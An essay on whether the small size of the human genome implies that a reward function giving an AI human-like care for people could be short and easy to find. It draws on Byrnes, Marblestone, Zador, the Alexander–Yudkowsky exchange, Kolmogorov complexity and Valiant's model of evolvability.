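# Short Description Length and the Difficulty of Finding an Evolved Reward Function

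## Innate drives, the genome and the argument in outline

A reward function is the rule that turns what happens to a learning agent into the signal it learns from. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that scored well. The rule can be a single line, such as one point for winning a game of chess and none for losing. The same program will learn Go instead if it is given a different rule. Without a reward function, it learns nothing useful. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which will emit random outputs forever if its reward is fixed at zero.

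An innate drive, such as hunger or the dislike of pain, is a genetically specified tendency to find something rewarding or aversive before any learning. Together, an animal's innate drives make up its brain's reward function. Natural selection ranks organisms by reproductive success, but reproductive success is not itself one of these drives. In an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains that a reward for surviving or reproducing would arrive too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution built intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and company.

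The human genome is small, which limits how long a specification of our innate drives can be. A specification here is any written form of a reward function, whether DNA, program code or prose. The argument is that this limit doesn't show that programmers could write a reward function for an AI that cares about people, because a short specification can still be hard to find. Evolution found our drives through a very long search under ancestral conditions, meaning the bodies, surroundings and companions our ancestors had. Designers who cannot repeat that search may have no way to find an equivalent specification, even a short one.

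### Learning and steering

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones and improve only with experience. Genes still specify its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns.

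The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth. It runs reflexes and sends the learning subsystem its training signals, including reward. One reflex in mice uses a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes illustrates the division between the subsystems with a hypothetical bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song sounds right but doesn't encode how to sing one. The learning subsystem learns to sing by trial and error. Most people would call the adult bird's song innate, though the genome encodes only the ability to judge it.

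Social drives are harder to fit into this scheme. Talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone imagined the shame of misdescribing a theory by the AI researcher Yann LeCun while LeCun was listening. LeCun and podcasts played no part in human evolution. The neurons that represent them come to do so within one person's lifetime, in places no gene could specify beforehand, yet the shame attaches to them. The symbol grounding problem is how to connect an innate rule to concepts that the brain acquires later and that carry no labels the genome could refer to. Marblestone recalled Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying on the same podcast that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Byrnes has proposed that parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict the steering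 subsystem's reactions, such as a flinch, and so come to trigger them in response to abstract cues like the word “spider”. Marblestone likes the theory but calls it “far from validated in its details”.

Many researchers would reject the two-part picture. Byrnes lists among them evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the cortex has innate specialised modules, and people who describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that leaves the newborn cortex already able to do useful things. The physical evidence somewhat favours Byrnes's view but doesn't settle the question. Marblestone points to a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions contain species-specific rules, but we can't tell what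 the cells compute from a count of cell types.

The dispute matters for AI because, if Byrnes is right, the drives form a fairly separate piece of logic that someone could, in principle, write out and attach to a different learner. If the modular camp is right, some of what makes people decent to each other is part of the learner itself, and copying only the reward function would leave that out.

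### The genomic bottleneck

On either view, whatever is innate must be encoded in the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, called this constraint the genomic bottleneck and estimated its size. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or somewhat under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, or some 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's entire capacity.

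The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could list every connection between the worm's neurons. There are 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which by the same arithmetic comes to around seven kilobytes, and the wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. A mammal's genome has to hold rules for wiring instead. A short rule can specify a large network. For example, “connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours” wires a grid of any size. Rules can also produce quite particular behaviour. Zador's best example is from deer mice: closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

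Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, have since restated the problem in terms of artificial networks to study it quantitatively. A more recent experiment of the same kind, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), compared networks whose connection strengths came from a compressed code with networks trained directly. The compressed networks performed as well as the directly trained ones on both test tasks.

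The genomic bottleneck puts an upper limit on how much information the genome can hold about innate drives, but it doesn't show how much of the genome goes to drives and how much to livers or learning rules. Patel suggested that a small genome makes sense if evolution's discoveries are mainly in the reward function, since each reward might take one line of code and a thousand such lines take up very little space. These figures are order-of-magnitude guesses, and nobody has counted the lines.

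*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points out that developmental noise and environmental influences add variation that nobody could predict from the genome alone. Noise can't store a drive, but a stable environment can help produce one, because a short rule in the genome can rely on surroundings that were always there when it evolved.

### The conversation between Alexander and Yudkowsky

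The argument about AI designers comes out of a chatroom conversation of 2022 between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which appeared as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities.)

Alexander observed that when parents punish children for stealing, a few learn only to avoid getting caught, but most acquire at least some real aversion to stealing. He asked why an AI in training shouldn't do the same. Yudkowsky replied that punishment works on children because of what is already in them. He compared this to animals that grow thicker coats in cold weather. Their response doesn't mean that the information about fur was in the weather, or that another species would grow a coat if put out in the snow. Growing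 fur in response to a cold sensor takes more innate machinery than growing it regardless. On this view, upbringing assembles human niceness from a “prespecified parts list”.

The length of that list is open to dispute. Yudkowsky cited the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people pick which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. They do badly when the rule concerns arbitrary letters and numbers and much better when it concerns catching cheats, and the usual explanation is an innate cheater detector. In the comments on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, one reader suspected that people find some rules more sensible than others. Another tried the puzzle on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model with no evolved instincts. It failed ten times out of ten on the standard version and succeeded nine times out of ten when the rule was about keeping hands off hot stoves. This suggests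 that a similar pattern can come from learning alone, though ten trials of one model prove little about people.

Alexander then asked whether Yudkowsky would know how to give an AI such built-in parts. Yudkowsky answered that they came from a particular kind of search, by mutation and sexual recombination, through compact rules for wiring neurons. He added that they also reflect the conditions of that search, which “are not simple”. The textbook model of cooperation is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Yudkowsky's account of the ancestral game adds imperfect reputations and an arms race between deceivers and people trying to detect them, which neither side quite won. To get humans again, he said, one would have to “Rerun something a lot like Earth”, and he assumed that he and Alexander would both have moral objections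 to doing that to sentient beings.

Alexander later asked why designers can't observe how evolution implemented human morality and give AIs the same design, without rerunning evolution. Yudkowsky said this wouldn't work with anything like current methods. He argued that gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that trains today's networks, will never turn a giant network into something like an evolved human with a childhood and, by his rough estimate, 7.5 megabytes of brain-wiring information. A commenter objected that Alexander was suggesting people write the 7.5 megabytes themselves, much as they already write a network's layout and the conditions that trigger reward, so gradient descent would never have to find them.

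The objection looks correct, and it moves the disagreement to whether people could write such a thing. Another of Yudkowsky's remarks matters more to that question. He said that nobody can explain how genetic wiring rules build empathy, and he thought we understood this not much better than we understood the insides of GPT-2, an early language model. Yet he also sketched how empathy might work. A brain that already predicts other people by pretending to be them would actually feel some of what it simulates. That would need only “extremely simple circuits” on top of a great deal of older machinery. If he is right, the addition is tiny but useless without that machinery.

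### The argument in five premises

Neither man set the argument out in steps. Laid out that way, it needs five premises.

1. Human drives have a short description.
2. A short description can be costly to find. The search cost is the number of candidates someone must try before hitting on an acceptable one, multiplied by the cost of testing each. The combination of a safe is short too.
3. Evolution paid a large search cost for the drives.
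4. Few alternatives would do, and those only under certain conditions. In other words the tolerance, the share of candidate specifications that give an acceptable result, is low.
5. Designers can neither repeat the search nor get the answer another way.

From these it follows that designers may be unable to write an equivalent specification, short as it is.

The first premise is a concession that makes the conclusion surprising but does not support it. The third is weaker on its own than it looks, because evolution searches slowly. Yudkowsky himself notes that even a pretty good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to become standard in a population. A huge amount of search might therefore reflect the method more than the difficulty of the target. So the argument needs the fourth premise. If a large share of candidates would work, designers could reach one with a few informed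 guesses, however much search evolution needed.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which has to exclude every other way of finding the drives, including reverse-engineering them from the brain. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky attached a strange importance to evolution having found the learning process, when only the process itself affects what an agent learns. This is a fair point. A long search in the past is evidence about how hard the drives are to find, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding them by other means. The same commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that one might get a suitable learning process by evolving it in silicon with huge amounts of computing power. If the recollection is accurate, even Yudkowsky treats repeating the search as a question of having enough computing power.

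### Two meanings of “equivalent”

The conclusion also depends on what the new specification must match. On a strict reading, designers would have to reproduce human drives, so that the AI found rewarding what people find rewarding. On a looser one, they would need an agent that cares about people, by whatever means. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes makes a similar distinction between "social-instinct AGI", in which designers give the system something like human social instincts, and "controlled AGI", in which they look for some other way to keep it doing what they intend. He adds that the two may overlap.

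Yudkowsky's line about rerunning Earth concerns how to get humans again, so it applies to the strict sense and has little bearing on the looser one. The looser target may well be easier, because an agent that cares about people does not need human jealousy or a taste for sugar, and many different reward functions might produce it. If many would, the tolerance would be higher and the search would take less computation.

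Its disadvantage is that nobody has a working example of it, whereas there are billions of people to study for the strict target. But people are also an imperfect example of caring. Some are sociopaths, and many who are kind to their friends are indifferent to strangers, so even a faithful copy of human drives, running in a machine with a very different body and upbringing, might not produce what the designers wanted. In 2026 Byrnes still said that “no one knows” which code, combined with the right training environment, would produce it.

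## How short a description of human drives could be

The length of code describing human drives depends a great deal on what the machine that reads it can already do.

### Description length

The usual measure is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object and then stops. In symbols,

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object as a string of bits, |p| is the length of a program p, and U is the reference machine that runs the program. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which has a tiny description length because one line of code prints it. A short program also produces the digits of π, even though they look random. Most strings have no such program, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one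 string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

A reward function is a rule rather than a string, so the definition of complexity needs a small extension. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. By this definition, a reward function can have a short description even though it assigns a value to more situations than anyone could list.

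An object may have a shorter program in one language than in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c, which depends on the machines but not on x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof starts with the shortest Java program that prints x and a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP. The compiler followed by the Java program is a LISP program that prints x, so the shortest LISP description is longer than the Java one by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works with the two languages swapped.

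The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones. *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) warns that it "can be large", and Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that it means little to assign a particular number to a particular object. The claim that human drives take a few kilobytes assigns such a number. A compiler for a practical programming language is usually much longer than that, so the figure means something only if we name the language.

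Another difficulty is that no program can calculate K for arbitrary strings. Finding a short program for an object, or compressing it with a tool such as gzip, gives an upper bound on K, but in general there is no way to show that no shorter program exists.

Conditional description length is the length of the shortest program for x when the machine also gets some other information y for free:

K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

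*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls y "side information". Side information can make the description much shorter. *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) describes a natural example in ants. A pheromone trail carries very little information, but other ants can find the food by combining the trail with what they can tell from their surroundings. Similarly, an English sentence can specify a lot to a language model but nothing to a pocket calculator.

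### From 750 megabytes to 7.5

The genome's three billion letters come to 750 megabytes. (Patel gives three gigabytes, which is the size if each letter takes up a whole byte.) Yudkowsky gets from there to 7.5 megabytes by supposing that 90% of the genome is junk, which leaves 75 megabytes, and that a tenth of the remainder is for wiring the brain. He introduces these percentages with “let's say”, and neither is a measurement. If the share that isn't junk and the brain's share of it were both three times as large, the answer would be nearly 70 megabytes, and if both were a third as large, it would be under one megabyte.

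Even a correct figure for brain wiring would only be an upper bound on the description length of the drives, because it would also include the cortex's layout and learning rules. Natural selection also didn't particularly favor the shortest encoding of any of this, so a programmer might express the same logic in much less space.

Marblestone told Patel that much of the genome goes towards having a working cell at all, including the machinery for getting energy, recycling waste and replicating, which we share with yeast. When Patel asked how many nucleotides or megabases the steering subsystem takes up, Marblestone said he didn't know. He suggested finding out by identifying the genes that distinguish the cell types of the hypothalamus and brainstem and specify how those cells connect, then adding up how much of the genome those genes occupy.

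The upper bound does rule out a reward function that is anything like an arbitrary table. An animal whose brainstem distinguished only thirty yes-or-no features, such as “dark above” or “salt on tongue”, could tell apart 2³⁰ situations, or about a billion. A table that recorded one bit for each, good or bad, would take 134 megabytes, about eighteen times Yudkowsky's allowance for the entire brain. Human senses supply far more than thirty features, so our reward function has to be a set of rules that each cover a great many situations. This part of the case for a short description looks solid.

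### Counting lines

Patel's thousand one-line rewards give a more direct estimate. At 40 to 80 characters a line, they take up 40 to 80 kilobytes. Compressors usually shrink source code several-fold, so the compressed version might take up 10 or 20 kilobytes.

The closest thing to a considered estimate seems to come from an exchange between Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about neuroscience and AI. Byrnes reports the exchange in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). He proposed that a full description of a human's reward function “would probably take like thousands of lines of pseudocode”, meaning an informal outline of a program, and Cannell said this sounded reasonable. Their agreement is some evidence for the estimate because they disagree about most of the details. Five thousand such lines would be 200 to 400 kilobytes before compression. The estimate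 is still a guess by two well-informed people, and neither derived it from a count.

A few kilobytes, or about a hundred lines, is an assumption, and it's lower than either of these guesses. It may also be too low. According to Marblestone's *Asterisk* essay, Byrnes expects the steering subsystem to send out perhaps hundreds to thousands of different training signals. Even fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which trains a different compartment of a learning centre in the fly's brain. If humans have four hundred signals, a four-kilobyte specification leaves ten bytes, or ten characters, to describe everything that triggers each one. That would be enough only if the signals shared most of their logic.

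Which of these figures is right may not matter much. Programmers routinely write programs longer than 400 kilobytes, so typing out a specification of any of these lengths would not be the difficulty. Underestimating the length also wouldn't weaken the argument about AI designers, since a longer specification is, if anything, harder to get right.

### What the short figure leaves out

A more serious problem is that a line of pseudocode can hide almost any amount of computation behind a name. “Reward friendship” is seventeen characters long, but it is a short description only if something else already computes friendship. Anyone who has to supply that computation should count its length too.

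One recent project shows both how well short reward code can work and what it depends on. Gureckis and Lake, with their colleagues, collected games that people made up for themselves to play alone and turned each into a small program that scores a record of someone's behaviour. The programs combine symbolic operations and can require events to happen in a certain order. They can be compact because the programming language already has symbols for the things the games are about. A newborn's brain has no such language for friends, insults or promises. (The games are also goals that people invent, not innate drives.)

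DNA does nothing until a cell reads it, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes development as “uncompressing” the genome's rules into a brain. In the terms of the invariance theorem, the genome is a program for one unusual reference machine, a fertilised egg in a womb. To translate its length into a length in Python, we'd have to add the length of a compiler, in this case a simulation of how cells read DNA and grow into a brain. Nobody knows how long that simulation would be, so strictly speaking the genome's size doesn't limit how long the drives would be in ordinary code.

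I̶n practice the gap is probably smaller than it sounds.

Mice and humans have different drives but much the same machinery for reading DNA, so most of what is distinctive about human drives must be specified in the DNA itself.

Stable surroundings also shorten the genome. Once the environment, or another process in the body, reliably produces a cue, the genome no longer has to encode it. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) calls this developmental compression. A designer who copied only what remained in the genome would lack whatever the environment supplied.

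Drives also depend on innate detectors. A rule like "if something skitters towards you, flinch" needs a visual system that can recognise skittering, and it can't use the visual cortex, which hasn't learned anything yet. The steering subsystem has its own small visual area, the superior colliculus. Patel remarked that every drive must somehow connect to this second visual system. Marblestone agreed that this was complicated and added that the brain must also build innate systems for hearing, touch and navigation. These detectors seem to have short descriptions because they are crude. Byrnes notes that the so-called innate human face detector actually detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and that the one mice use for incoming birds responds to any dark blob expanding in the upper visual field.

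The figure also leaves out the learning algorithm and, above all, a lifetime of experience. Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come “directly or indirectly” from the innate reward function. The indirect part is very large. Yudkowsky points out that an adult contains far more than 7.5 megabytes of information. The spinal cord alone, with about 70 million neurons, probably holds more than that, and he estimates that the brain learns from terabytes of data. So a few hundred kilobytes wouldn't describe what any adult cares about, even if they could describe the drives.

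### How innate rules reach learned concepts

A rule about friends or insults runs into the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes writes in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) that the brain's learned model of the world probably takes up several gigabytes. An innate circuit for such a rule has to react to the right patterns in that model and not to millions of others.

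Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that genes can't directly specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death, their family, or someone of higher status. If designers want an AI that values trees, they can't write code in advance that looks up the trained network's concept of a tree, because nobody can say before training where that concept will be or what form it will take. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle with the concept of death. Genes can specify circuits that attach to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places.

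"Reward friendship" could have a short description if your brain were given as side information. By the genomic bottleneck calculation, picking out one neuron in a human brain takes about 37 bits. If a thousand neurons in your brain stood for your friends, a list of them would take 37,000 bits, or less than five kilobytes. The obstacle is that this list would be wrong for everybody else, and the genome has to work in every brain before that brain has learned anything.

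Genes could wire an innate circuit to a concept if that concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone, but Turner argues that people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss theirs, yet blind people care about others. This seems a good reason to doubt that fixed locations explain much. Genes might still access concepts in some other way, and Turner's estimate of the chance that they do access several such concepts has varied between 3% and 8%.

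Marblestone's spider example, which follows Byrnes's theory, describes one way genes could produce a fear of spiders without specifying the concept of a spider. A detector in the superior colliculus triggers a flinch when something small, dark and high-contrast moves fast towards the body, and the flinch lowers reward. By itself, this teaches the animal little more than to avoid that situation.

The flinch also serves as a training signal for a group of neurons elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, which learn to predict flinches milliseconds to seconds ahead. This predictor starts with many inputs from the learned model of the world. The inputs that help it predict keep their connections, and the rest weaken. Neurons that represent spiders are among the helpful inputs, and they also become active when someone says the word "spider". The predictor therefore fires when you hear that there's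 a spider on your back. Its output goes to the steering subsystem, which can use predicted flinches as well as real ones to calculate reward.

Patel asked how this could work, given that nobody had trained the brain on that sentence. Marblestone answered that the predictor generalises because its inputs are so different from the detector's. The detector receives only a crude image, while the predictor uses everything the cortex has learned.

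The genes specify a detector, a reaction, a rule for training predictors and a connection from the predictor back to the steering subsystem, but nothing that refers to the word "spider". This avoids Turner's obstacle because no innate circuit has to search the cortex for the concept of a spider. Learning attaches the concept to an output, and the genes have already fixed where that output goes. This also saves space in the genome, since one training rule can serve hundreds of predictors and each new drive needs only its own detector and reaction. Marblestone calls it “potentially a really compact solution”.

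Byrnes discusses a similar case in baby geese, which follow whatever conspicuous object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. On his account, a simple detector responds to anything roughly mother-like during those hours and trains a predictor to recognise that object. The training then stops permanently, leaving a predictor that responds to one particular goose, although no gene describes her. Goslings also imprint on boots and boxes, as one would expect if the detector is crude and relies on the mother being nearby. Byrnes says this account is plausible, but he hasn't read enough of the literature to know if it's correct.

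Some evidence suggests that the general approach can work. Marblestone describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that started with a simple detector for one object making another move, which was enough to label hands. With an innate face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, the model could then infer where people were looking. In songbirds, some dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird memorised from its tutor. This reward depends on a learned memory, so some evolved reward functions do use what the animal has learned. Neither result shows that human shame or friendship works this way.

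One critic thought Turner had made the problem look harder than it is, because evolution built circuits for hunger, fear and fighting long before there was a cortex. The cortex learned, among other things, to predict the body signals those circuits produce, so its concepts were tied to the circuits from the beginning. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but he asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts. The two positions are close, since both hold that genes act through simple signals that learned concepts come to predict.

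Turner takes the obstacle as strong evidence that the innate machinery is relatively simple. But in the Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes says that the reward functions behind revenge or a sense of fairness must be “far more convoluted” than anything he has seen in the literature, because they have to get around the same obstacle. Both could be right, since each detector may be very simple while the arrangement of detectors, predictors and reactions that produces a desire for revenge is hard to guess.

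### A few drives or many

Cannell accepts much the same mechanism, which he calls proxy matching. A crude innate circuit fires at the same time as a learned one, which helps the brain find the learned circuit. He and Byrnes disagree about how many drives depend on this mechanism. Byrnes thinks there are many specific drives, while Cannell thinks a few simple ones, plus learning, can account for most of what people want. Cannell's main drives are curiosity and empowerment (roughly, having many options in the future), and he adds innate circuits for sexual attraction and altruism.

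Their test case was taste in landscapes. When choosing among standard photographs, young children from different countries tend to prefer savannas with trees, and people in many countries like pictures with water in them. Some evolutionary psychologists conclude that we innately like the habitat where our ancestors evolved. Cannell thinks this is probably false. Animals look at things partly to get information, and he thinks a drive for information explains nearly all of human aesthetics, with exceptions such as sexual attraction.

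Byrnes agrees that genes don't encode a liking for water and trees as such. He thinks a proper tree detector is impossible with about 25,000 genes and a small, low-resolution superior colliculus. He proposes instead that we find a scene pleasant when some simple function of the visual input is high. He argues that an animal in the wrong habitat may starve or get eaten without warning, so it can't learn by trial and error where to live. A crude visual reward would keep it in better places on average.

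Byrnes and Cannell could not agree on why you might still like the view from your window after three years of looking at the same river, with never a boat or animal on it. Byrnes says the view now has roughly no information value, so something else must explain why you like it. Cannell says that the light and weather keep changing and that the river suggests places to explore. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what F is and that it might respond just as strongly to some abstract paintings. Neither theory predicts what people will hang on their walls, so it's hard to see how this example could settle the argument.

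Social status is a more important case. Cannell thinks babies learn to control whatever affects them, which at first is mostly their own limbs and later includes their parents' beliefs. A desire for status would follow without any gene for it. Byrnes replies that he'd be much happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that some obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for his career. He adds that people vary a lot in how much they crave admiration, and that some psychopaths seem to hardly want it. Innate drives such as hunger vary like this, whereas nearly everyone learns generally useful tricks like scratching an itch with their fingernails.

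Part of the disagreement is about computation. Description length doesn't depend on how long a program runs. "Keep your options open" is a very short rule, but working out which actions keep them open can be extremely hard, and Byrnes doesn't believe infants can do it. He thinks we evolved a longer list of approximations that are easier to compute, such as a fear of heights. Cannell replies that deep learning experiments and neuroscience both support a general empowerment signal in infants.

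The evidence from animals somewhat favours Byrnes. Marblestone's essay cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and company rewarding. These neurons look like a dedicated circuit for a specific social drive. But the work didn't examine the drive for status in people, and Cannell already accepts that some social circuitry is innate.

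Both men accept thousands of lines, so their dispute affects length less than one might expect. Byrnes's rough impression is that Cannell expects about five separate innate social reactions, while Byrnes expects about thirty. Byrnes has also said he is open to the possibility that two or three circuits produce the most important features of human social life and hundreds of others add only subtle details. In that case, an adequate approximation could be much shorter than a complete description, but a designer would still need to know which two or three circuits to write.

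## Why a short description can be hard to find

A four-kilobyte file has 32,768 bits, so there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible files of that size, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and testing a trillion files a second for each atom since the Big Bang would have covered only about 10¹¹⁰ files. So if only one file would work, neither people nor evolution could find it by blind trial. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) starts from the same observation about organisms in general, that a purely random search would take exponential time, much too long to explain existing biological structures.

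This count depends only on length. The difficulty of a search also depends on how many of the files would work and how much the searcher learns from each failure.

### Blind trial

If a share f of all candidates is acceptable and the searcher picks candidates at random, the first success takes 1/f tries on average. If one candidate in a million is acceptable, that means about a million tries. The same difficulty can be measured in bits as log₂(1/f), the number of times you would have to halve the field of candidates to leave only the acceptable ones. One in a million takes about 20 halvings, or 20 bits of selection.

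Neither expression includes the length of the candidates. If 20 particular bits of the four-kilobyte file had to be right and the other 32,748 could be anything, a million tries would be enough, as they would be for a three-byte file with 20 such bits. If every bit of the four-kilobyte file had to be right, the search would again take 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ tries.

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), points out that proteins doing apparently identical jobs in different species differ by several percent. He concludes that a sizable fraction of a genome's capacity records "frozen accidents", choices that could as well have gone another way. A specification of human drives presumably contains such accidents too, though only experiments could show how many.

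The length of a description sets an upper limit on the average number of attempts needed to find it by random search. Bennett imagines a monkey typing programs at random on a keyboard with two keys. The chance that it types one particular program of k bits is 2⁻ᵏ, so on average it needs about 2ᵏ attempts, or fewer if other programs do the same job. Shortening a specification by ten bits lowers the limit about a thousandfold. For a specification measured in kilobytes, the limit is still far too high to show that the search is feasible.

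### Testing one part at a time

Suppose a specification has eight parts with sixteen options each, and only one combination is right. It takes 32 bits to write down. If you can only test the whole specification, you may have to try all 16⁸ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. If you can test each part separately, you need at most 8 × 16 = 128 trials. The length and the number of right combinations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the kind of test available.

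In intermediate cases, the searcher can tell when a group of parts is right but not when a single part is. If the groups are pairs, the search takes up to 4 × 256 = 1,024 trials, and if they are two groups of four, it takes up to 131,072. The number of trials depends mostly on how many parts have to be right at once before the searcher notices any improvement. A safe would not be secure if its wheels clicked audibly at the right numbers, because a thief could then find each number separately.

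Some drives look easy for evolution to test separately. Hunger, for example, helps an animal whether or not it also feels shame. In Byrnes's account of how a fear of spiders could arise, a detector for skittering things is useless unless it triggers a flinch, but the two together protect the animal even without a predictor, so evolution could have added the predictor later. Nobody seems to have worked out a similar sequence for shame or a sense of fairness, and several of their parts may have had to evolve together.

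Biologists describe such differences using a fitness landscape, a map on which each point is a candidate, similar candidates are close together, and height represents fitness. If each part raises fitness on its own, there is a slope to climb from anywhere on the map, but if only the complete combination works, the map is flat except for one spike.

The size of a search space matters much less than its shape, as SE Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI*. The proteins with which we see red and green are about 96% alike. Assembling the green one from nothing would be wildly improbable, but getting to it from the red one is fairly easy. Gyges compares people who reason only from the size of the space to someone who thinks nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The essay's main target is Yudkowsky, whom Gyges accuses of making the same mistake when he concludes from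 the vast number of possible minds that we won't get an AI with goals we like.

The figure of 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ is open to the same complaint on its own, and Gyges is right that it settles nothing. But a search landscape that is smooth for one goal can be rough for another. Evolution climbed towards reproductive success, while someone who wants an AI that cares about people needs a slope towards that goal and a way to measure progress. Gyges answers that AI developers don't start from a random point, since they build on human data and working systems. That claim about the starting point needs its own evidence.

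### What selection can find

Valiant turned the question of which landscapes evolution can climb into mathematics. In his model an organism faces n yes-or-no conditions, and for each combination x of them there is a best response t(x), which is +1 for acting and −1 for holding back. The organism follows its own rule r. Its score is

Perf(r) = Σₓ t(x) r(x) D(x)

where D(x) is how often combination x comes up. A rule that is always right scores 1 and a rule that is always wrong scores −1. Selection has only this total to go on, or rather an estimate of it from a limited number of experiences. A class of targets counts as evolvable if small mutations and selection reliably get close to the best score from any starting rule, using a population and a number of generations that grow only polynomially with n. Polynomial growth means growth like n² or n³, as opposed to doubling with every added condition.

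He compares two classes of target, conjunctions and parity functions. In both, the unknown is a subset of the n conditions. A conjunction is the rule "act if every condition in the subset holds", and a parity function is the rule "act if an odd number of them hold". Either takes n bits to write down. With a hundred conditions, there are about 10³⁰ possible subsets.

Conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Valiant proved this for conjunctions with no negated conditions. Suppose the target is "act if conditions 1 and 4 hold" and the organism starts with "act if condition 2 holds", which scores 0. A mutation that swaps condition 2 for condition 1 raises the score to 0.5, and another that adds condition 4 raises it to 1. With n conditions, there are only about n² such mutations to try at each step, so a moderately sized population can cover them all.

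Parity functions are not evolvable. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all combinations, so every wrong one scores 0 against the right one, even one with 49 of 50 conditions correct. Selection therefore can't favor candidates that are closer to the right function. Valiant shows that evolving one would require either an exponentially large population or exponentially many generations.

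Yet parity functions are easy to learn from individual cases. Each case, with its right answer, gives one linear equation about which conditions are in the subset. With a hundred conditions, slightly more than a hundred random cases are normally enough, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly. The target and its length are the same as before, but the searcher now gets each answer separately instead of a total, and so can do algebra on the answers. A later survey, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), states that evolution in Valiant's sense can find exactly the classes that a learner could find by proposing rules and being told only how well each one correlates with the target.

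We can't tell from these results whether human drives resemble conjunctions or parity functions. Valiant's proofs concern simple logical rules and a single stage of evolution. He suggests that real evolution proceeds in many stages, and that each target becomes reachable through a lucky combination of the environment and what earlier stages produced. Sexual reproduction may also help. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *Satisfiability and Evolution*, prove that with recombination, a trait that depends on a complicated combination of genes can spread through a population in polynomially many generations, even if its advantage is small.

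Since our drives evolved, there was presumably a path to them that selection could follow under ancestral conditions. This is mildly encouraging about the search landscape, but less so for a designer, because the path may have started from an animal that already had most of the machinery.

### The best general search method

A designer can use search methods other than mutation and selection. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin partly answered the question of how well the best possible method could do. He found a search method that is at most a constant factor slower than any other, for any problem where one can check a proposed answer.

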